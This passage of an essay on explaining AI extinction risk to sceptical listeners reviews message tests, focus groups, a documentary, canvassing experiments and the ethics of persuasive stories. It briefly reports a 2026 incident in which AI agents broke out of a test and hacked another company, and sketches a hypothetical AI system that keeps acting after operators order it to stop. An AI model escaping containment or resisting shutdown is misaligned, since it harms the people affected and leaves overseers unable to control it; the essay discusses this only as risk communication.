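People are also poor judges of what would move them, as the decoy argument about music in the 2024 poll showed. A respondent may pick the message about jobs because she thinks it is true or already worries about it, yet she may not write to anyone. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

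Other tests have found that messages about work are popular, but they have the same kind of limit. Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* asked US voters whether they agreed with statements about AI. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement described AI as working against "the working man". The survey didn't test whether the statement changed anyone's view. Messages that repeat what people already believe have an advantage in this kind of test, and Hoes and Gilardi found that people already considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

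Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pooled experiments testing more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for the Democratic Party more than messages on other topics. Although the experiments measured actual change, it was in party support, not in beliefs about AI. Messages about jobs can also be just as unreliable as messages about extinction. One script opens by saying that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, and the presentation gives no source for the figure.

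Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public, so they are campaigners testing their own strategy. They have good reason to want an accurate answer, because a campaign built on the wrong theme would waste money. But they had argued against messages about extinction before they reported the test, which they call a validation. Researchers in that position may unknowingly write weaker messages for the theme they expect to fail. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length, but that does not make them equally well written. A fairer test would have supporters of each theme write its messages.

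Their case for talking about jobs and children also depends on the hope that anger about a specific harm, such as suicides linked to chatbots, will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They compare this to how people came to treat air quality, biodiversity and energy security as a single issue called "the environment". They admit that a campaign could instead end in age limits for chatbots, which would do little about loss of control. If the aim is for listeners to understand the risk of extinction, even a successful message about jobs would not achieve it.

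### From jobs to Hugging Face

A speaker can talk about both present problems and catastrophic ones. Engagious tested a script that covered them in that order. In its dial tests, people in a focus group turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of the message. The first round was on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August.

The second script started with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then gave the account of the Hugging Face attack, followed by future dangers: people causing catastrophes with AI, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans on its own. It ended with proposed rules, including an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. Engagious reports that this sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies.

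Conservatives found catastrophic risks plausible only once the script included the attack. The firm had expected the speaker to gain credibility by discussing present worries, which would then help him raise catastrophic risks. The result suggests that concern about jobs may not spread to larger risks by itself.

The account of the Hugging Face incident is both a story and evidence that AI systems can do such things, so its success doesn't show that stories work better than arguments. Researchers could separate the effects of story and evidence by giving some people the incident as a story, others the same facts as a list of findings, and others an invented story of the same kind. If the list persuaded people as much as the true story did, and the invented story persuaded them less, the evidence would matter more than the story form.

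We also can't tell whether the order of topics helped, because no group heard about the future dangers first, or about Hugging Face without the part on jobs and children. Someone who wants to discuss loss of control might do just as well by starting with the Hugging Face incident.

Focus groups are good for finding out why a message fails. In the first round, the claim that AI was making people dumber did poorly because users didn't think it applied to them, although they worried about children. A poll could have shown that the claim was unpopular without showing why. The second script instead called AI "dehumanizing", which did much better. The groups also raised objections a writer might not expect. Conservatives accepted particular rules more readily than "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules.

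Focus groups are much worse at measuring how well a message works. Participants hear one another, so one person's horror can make others react more strongly. Even if a firm selects participants carefully, a few groups can't show what share of the country would agree. Engagious doesn't publish the number of participants or their scores, so outsiders can't check how much the Hugging Face account affected them.

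The firm also tested an optimistic script from the opposing side, and participants found its claims about health, food and the economy hard to believe. The problem may have been the script rather than the case for optimism, and a company that sells AI could probably write a better script.

### Have events overtaken the tests?

The Seismic test took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues cited the lack of precedent as one reason people find extinction from AI too abstract. A message about losing control could now describe systems that did something their operators had not authorised. Such a message might do better than in October 2025, particularly among people who had dismissed the idea as science fiction.

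Familiar films may also make a real incident easier to understand, even if the words "killer robots" alone have no effect. Engagious notes that participants who heard about Hugging Face began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. However, the script had already mentioned the resemblance to Hollywood, which may be all that prompted these comparisons.

Opinion had also changed before that summer. In the comments on the 2023 study, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory wrote that more than 90% of participants had not mentioned AI or robots when asked for three possible causes of human extinction. By contrast, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll, completed on 3 June 2026, in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters said extinction from AI was likely. The two figures are not directly comparable, because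 people may accept a danger when asked about it that they would not have named themselves. Still, many people in a 2023 experiment were getting their first warning about AI, while most people in an experiment today would already have heard several.

Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. Blue Rose Research similarly found in early 2026 that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

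This supports part of the Seismic argument. If many people already think the danger is real but care more about other things, another message about how likely it is may not get them to act. A message about jobs could make AI matter more to them by connecting it to something they already care about. This is a guess, because MaxDiff did not measure how important people consider AI. A new test could show random groups the October 2025 messages, with and without an account of Hugging Face, then ask them to rank AI among other issues.

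### *The AI Doc*

The most prominent recent attempt to tell the public a story about AI risk is *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. It combines both forms in the table. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what world his son will live in, and the people he asks answer with arguments. They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Associated Press' *Dueling documentaries illuminate the promise and perils of artificial intelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast is so dark that he advises against having children, while the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis expects AI to give people extraordinary powers.

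The film's reception is well documented. Tom's Guide's *I cover AI for a living* describes how much it frightened one reviewer. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* accuses it of absorbing panic about AI instead of investigating it. The campaigner Tristan Harris, who appears in the film, hoped it would be for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* was for the climate. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) reports a well-attended campus screening followed by a discussion.

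None of this shows how *The AI Doc* (2026) changed viewers' beliefs, and no published study seems to have measured that. An Associated Press reporter thought the film was unlikely to make viewers share Roher's mixture of fear and hope, but this was a guess. Roher told Democracy Now! in October that he was "really scared", and he had spent far longer on the subject than a typical viewer.

Audience size doesn't settle whether stories and concrete harms work better either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series *SciShow* that received 1.8 million views. If the episode changed a small share of viewers' minds, it could matter more than a very persuasive lecture to a hundred people, but the view count doesn't show whether it changed any.

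An organiser could test the film cheaply at a screening like Dartmouth's by giving a questionnaire to a random half of the audience before the film and to the other half afterwards. Each person would answer only once, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The difference between the halves would show the film's immediate effect on people who had chosen to see it, a group that might not include listeners who consider the whole subject science fiction.

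## How should AI risk be explained to someone who disagrees?

The friend has an evening to explain AI risk to a listener who thinks losing control of AI is science fiction, and he has no documentary to show. Researchers have tested very little of the advice he could follow using messages about AI. The table shows how directly they have tested each piece of advice drawn from the earlier findings. "Tested elsewhere" means the evidence comes from topics other than AI, and "inferred" means nobody has tested the advice itself.

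| Advice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a recent incident instead of quoting company leaders | Tested on AI risk, weakly | Engagious's focus groups, without random assignment |
| Expect an expert figure to pull people towards it, up or down | Tested on AI risk, weakly | The informal polls of 2024 |
| Answer her actual reasons with evidence | Tested elsewhere | Conversations about conspiracy theories |
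| Avoid "you must" and "nobody can deny" | Tested elsewhere | Health messages, where the estimated cost was small |
| Say what people could do about the danger | Tested elsewhere | Fear appeals, mostly about health |
| Find out whether she doubts the danger or just thinks other problems matter more | Inferred | Reasons people gave for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement |
| Describe a future that goes well in equal detail | Inferred | Experiments on how people judge probabilities |

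### Stories on the doorstep

Most of this evidence comes from people who read or watched something alone. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters. The experiments tested the "non-judgmental exchange of narratives", in which canvasser and voter tell each other about relevant personal experiences and the canvasser doesn't criticise anything the voter says.

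The first experiment, in 2018, was about unauthorised immigrants. One group of voters had the full conversation, in which canvassers told a story about an immigrant they knew and asked the voter about a time when someone had shown them compassion. The canvassers also addressed misconceptions and argued for more inclusive policies. A second group had the same conversation without the stories, and a third had a one-minute chat about something else.

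The full conversation reduced prejudice and increased support for inclusive policies by 0.08 standard deviations compared with the chat. The arguments alone had an effect of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The 0.08 is small partly because it includes people who opened the door but soon ended the conversation. Among those who discussed the issue, the estimate was 0.12. The effect was still there about four and a half months later, after an election campaign full of hostile messages about immigration.

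The full conversations lasted 11 minutes on average and the ones without stories lasted 5, so length could explain some of the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did no better in their second experiment, which was about transgender people. In that experiment, canvassers who only showed and discussed a video of a transgender woman's story had about as much effect (0.08) as those who also exchanged stories with voters. In the third experiment, telephone conversations had an effect of 0.04.

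Later studies tested which parts of a canvassing conversation change attitudes. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, found that hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group was enough. Asking voters to recall a parallel experience of their own did not strengthen the effect. In *Listen for a change?*, trained canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly varied both whether the canvasser told a story and whether they listened attentively and without judgement. The story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive.

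The friend should still listen, because otherwise he won't know which objection to answer. He just shouldn't expect listening to change her mind.

Choosing which story to tell is harder. The canvassers wanted to change attitudes towards a group of people, and a true story about one member is some evidence about the group's lives. Humanity has not lost control of AI, so nobody can tell a true story about what that is like. The nearest true story he has is probably how he came to worry about it himself, including whatever he used to find silly about the idea.

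An experiment on a local dispute suggests that such a story might earn the friend a fairer hearing without changing her 2% estimate. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 198 parents read accounts from people for and against redrawing school zones. Some accounts were mostly experiences and others mostly opinions. On a five-point scale, parents who read about experiences had more respect for the people behind the accounts (3.72 against 3.29) and trusted them more (3.64 against 3.26). Their own positions on rezoning did not change detectably more than those of parents who read opinions, although groups of about 50 are too small to reveal a modest difference.

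### Answering objections

Someone who wants to persuade may prefer a one-sided message, which leaves out the opposing view. A two-sided message mentions that view, and a refutational two-sided message also answers the objection. In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe pooled research comparing one-sided and two-sided messages. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* reports that his review covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants.

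Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection and answered it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Those that didn't answer the objection were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible. An earlier meta-analysis found the same order. The informal 2024 polls also fit this pattern, since estimates of AI risk fell when counterarguments appeared under the arguments.

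The friend should therefore answer the listener's main objection if he has a good answer. This advice, which is tested elsewhere, suits him whether he wants to inform her or persuade her. *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006) lists other honest habits that commonly help persuasion, such as stating one's position clearly and spelling out the evidence. In tests, messages that stated their conclusion were generally more persuasive than messages that left it unstated, though one might expect people to resist them more. *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) describes one such pair of messages, AIDS announcements that either did or didn't explicitly recommend condoms.

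Honesty and persuasion conflict when the listener raises a good objection that the speaker can't answer. For example, she might say that nobody has a reliable method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If he admits that she is right, she will probably find his case less persuasive, which is the right result.

### Where the debunking structure fails

*The Debunking Handbook 2020* recommends four steps for correcting a myth: state the fact, warn that a myth is coming and mention it once, explain how it misleads, and state the fact again. The structure works well for a false belief about the present. If the listener thinks no AI researcher takes loss of control seriously, the friend could say:

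> "Many AI researchers take the risk seriously. It's a myth that none of them do. You may have got that idea from an interview with a researcher who laughed at the risk, but one person can't speak for the whole field. In a 2023 survey of researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5%."

If he uses the same four steps on her forecast, three of them fail. He has no fact to open with, only his own estimate. When he warns her about the myth, he is calling her judgement a myth, though it may turn out to be right. Repeating his estimate at the end adds no evidence, though it could still make the estimate feel truer. He can still use the remaining step and explain what went wrong in her reasoning, since she may have reasoned badly even if her 2% happens to be correct.

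Cook and BaerbelW add two pieces of advice that should also apply to AI risk. One is to worry less about overwhelming people with counterarguments, since the only study to test this directly found that a larger number of relevant counterarguments generally reduced misconceptions further. The other is to avoid stigmatising groups for holding a false belief, since this is more likely to polarise people than to change their minds. The friend should therefore avoid saying that office workers never see these things coming.

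Asking someone why they disagree carries some risk. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons to support the false claim. But the conversations about conspiracy theories also began with people's reasons and worked unusually well, so it seems safe to ask as long as the person asking is ready to respond to those reasons.

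### Three ways to say the same thing

Each of the messages below tells the listener that AI agents have already broken out of a test, that firms are giving AI systems more access with fewer checks, and that operators may one day be unable to stop one. The first is a flat correction:

> 1. "You're wrong that losing control of AI is science fiction."
> 2. "In July, AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company."
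> 3. "Firms are giving AI systems wider access and fewer checks, so one day an operator will order a system to stop and it won't."
> 4. "Nobody who has looked into this can deny it."

Line 1 makes the disagreement clear, and telling people plainly that they were wrong did no obvious harm in the conspiracy conversations. But the line treats a forecast as a factual error, so she may ask how he knows.

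Line 2 is the strongest because she can check it, but she may take it to prove too much or too little.

Line 3 gives a mechanism, but "will" implies certainty, and the friend himself thinks the chance is 30%. If she believes him, she will end up more alarmed than he is.

Line 4 uses the kind of wording that provokes reactance. It has no obvious benefit, and it's false, because many researchers who have looked into the question think a catastrophe is unlikely.

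The second message is an argument:

> "I think there's about a 30% chance that we lose control of AI within twenty years, though many people who study this think a catastrophe is much less likely. Firms are giving AI systems wider access and fewer checks, and in July some agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. It's true that your chatbot has only ever drafted letters, but it can't act on the firm's computers, and the systems I'm worried about can. So an operator might order one to stop and find that it doesn't. Which part of that seems weakest to you?"

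In line 1, he states his conclusion without telling her what to think. She may change her mind less if he includes the lower expert estimates than if he gives only his 30%, but she needs them to know how unusual his view is. She could also mistake the 30% for a measurement, so he should be ready to say that it's a judgement.

Line 2 gives his reasons. She can dispute how much one incident shows without having to deny that it happened.

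Line 3 raises an objection and answers it, which O'Keefe's results support, but this helps only if she holds that objection. If her objection is that governments should deal with climate change first, his best answer doesn't address it.

Line 4 says "might", so it matches his estimate. It may sound weak after the account of the attack.

Line 5 leaves the judgement to her, which may slightly reduce reactance, and lets him find out what to talk about next. It also encourages her to think of reasons against his view.

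The third message is a scenario:

"Here's one way we could lose control of AI. I think this exact version has a 1% chance of happening, and the chance of losing control in any way over twenty years is about 30%. Insurers hear that some AI agents broke out of a test in July and hacked another company, but they keep giving AI systems wider access because it saves money. They drop the human checks to keep up with competitors. One night a claims system keeps paying out after its operators order it to stop, and they can't shut it down without shutting down the company. It could also go well. One insurer keeps its checks and catches a similar fault within the hour, and the others copy it."

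Line 1 labels the story as one possibility and gives both probabilities. If he gave only the one-in-a-hundred figure, she might conclude that the whole risk is tiny. The label may not protect her much, though, because labelling a story as fiction made no detectable difference to what Green and Brock's readers believed.

Lines 2 and 3 are useful if they show her a route she had overlooked. Otherwise they only make a familiar one more vivid.

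Line 4 is set in insurance, her own industry. Personal stories made other risks feel closer to people, so this one might too. She knows insurance better than he does, and may point out that a bank would block the payments. Her objection would spoil the story, but he would learn something from it.

Line 5 gives the good outcome some detail as well. It will probably make the scenario less persuasive, and her estimate more balanced.

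Nobody has compared these three messages. The argument looks like the best place to start with this listener, because she disputes a forecast and the argument gives her reasons she can examine. The scenario is worth adding if she asks how such a thing could happen. The flat correction is worth keeping only for line 2.

### Is it fair to use a story?

Dahlstrom and Ho (2012), in *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science*, ask whether it is ethical for communicators to use a technique that works only while it stays hidden. They argue that stories persuade much less once people notice the intent to persuade, but can still help people understand something when their purpose is known. Using stories to explain is therefore easy to defend, while using them to persuade needs further justification.

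Persuasion may sometimes be justified, and a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke helps show when. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to escape and only needs to know how, so persuasion may be justified. In disputes like the one over abortion, people disagree about values, and science can't settle the disagreement. AI risk doesn't fit either case well. Hardly anyone wants humanity to lose control, but experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

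The other side holds that people who argue plainly also select and frame their facts. For example, the friend could cite the 2023 survey's median of 5% or its mean of 16.2%, which are both accurate but leave different impressions. Dahlstrom and Ho accept that every message has a frame, but point out that telling a story is a choice. They also see a drawback in refusing to tell one, because other people in the debate will tell stories anyway. Dahlstrom adds in *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences* (2014) that non-experts get most of their science from mass media, which already favour stories.

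Both sides have a point, but stories are more likely to mislead. If the friend quotes only the median, the listener can see what he is claiming and ask for other figures, whereas if he tells her about Maria, she may not notice that he is making a claim. He can fix much of this by saying what the story is meant to show. That might make it less persuasive, but probably not by much. A review of 1,149 studies covering 30 choices in message design found that the more persuasive option typically had an advantage of only about r = .10. The results also varied so much that the usually weaker option could easily do better the next time.

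He can check his story with three questions.

A story about AI risk can mislead people if the person telling it doesn't say how likely its events are. Dahlstrom and Ho give the example of a true story about someone who refused a vaccine and caught polio, which misleads because that outcome is so rare. Stating the probability helps, though perhaps not enough, since they cite research in which vivid cases distorted people's sense of a risk even when people were told that the risk was low.

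The second question is whether the causal steps are true, even if the characters are invented. Dahlstrom and Ho argue that a story about a fictional person living with the predicted sea level can give a more accurate idea of the future than a true story about the scientist who predicted it. By the same standard, Maria can be fictional, but AI assistants must be able to create accounts that get round a security check. If the friend isn't sure that the systems firms use can do this, he should say so.

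The third is whether he would accept the listener's answer if she understood everything and still said 2%. If not, he will be tempted to leave out whatever supports her view. Dahlstrom and Ho suggest that a story meant to inform could have several characters who represent different sides. Maria might have a colleague who has good reasons to expect the security check to hold.

He should also tell the listener that Maria is invented. For each account Overney and colleagues used, an AI model had merged several people's comments into one first-person story. One resident they interviewed objected that they had "created an avatar parent". In the experiment, several readers were upset to learn afterwards that AI had written the stories.

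### When the date passes

Dates in a scenario let people check it, which is good for honesty but puts the storyteller's reputation at risk. Anyone who took the title of *AI 2027* as a promise can hold its team to it within 15 months, even though the team had said that things would probably take longer.

How much trust the friend should lose after a failed forecast depends on how confident he was. Suppose the listener is undecided between his view and her own, on which the chance of losing control by the end of 2032 is 2%. If he had put that chance at 30% and nothing happens, the probability that his view was right falls from 50% to

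0.70 / (0.70 + 0.98) = 42%

If he had said 90%, it would fall to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.98), or about 9%. So he should lose little credibility on the subject when a modest forecast doesn't come true, but most of it when a confident one doesn't.

Real listeners may remember the date and forget the probability, or distrust other people who give similar warnings, though this is a guess. Dahlstrom and Ho raised the related question of whether telling stories could damage scientists' credibility, but they found no research on what the public expects of scientists.

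A detailed scenario is also very likely to be wrong about something. If insurers still employ human checkers in 2030, a listener who has heard only the friend's story may think the friend's whole case was wrong.

He should therefore leave out dates he can't give reasons for, and say in advance which failed predictions would change his mind. For example, he could tell her that he will lower his 30% estimate if most insurers still have people checking claims in 2030. If they do, he should bring it up himself and give her his new estimate.
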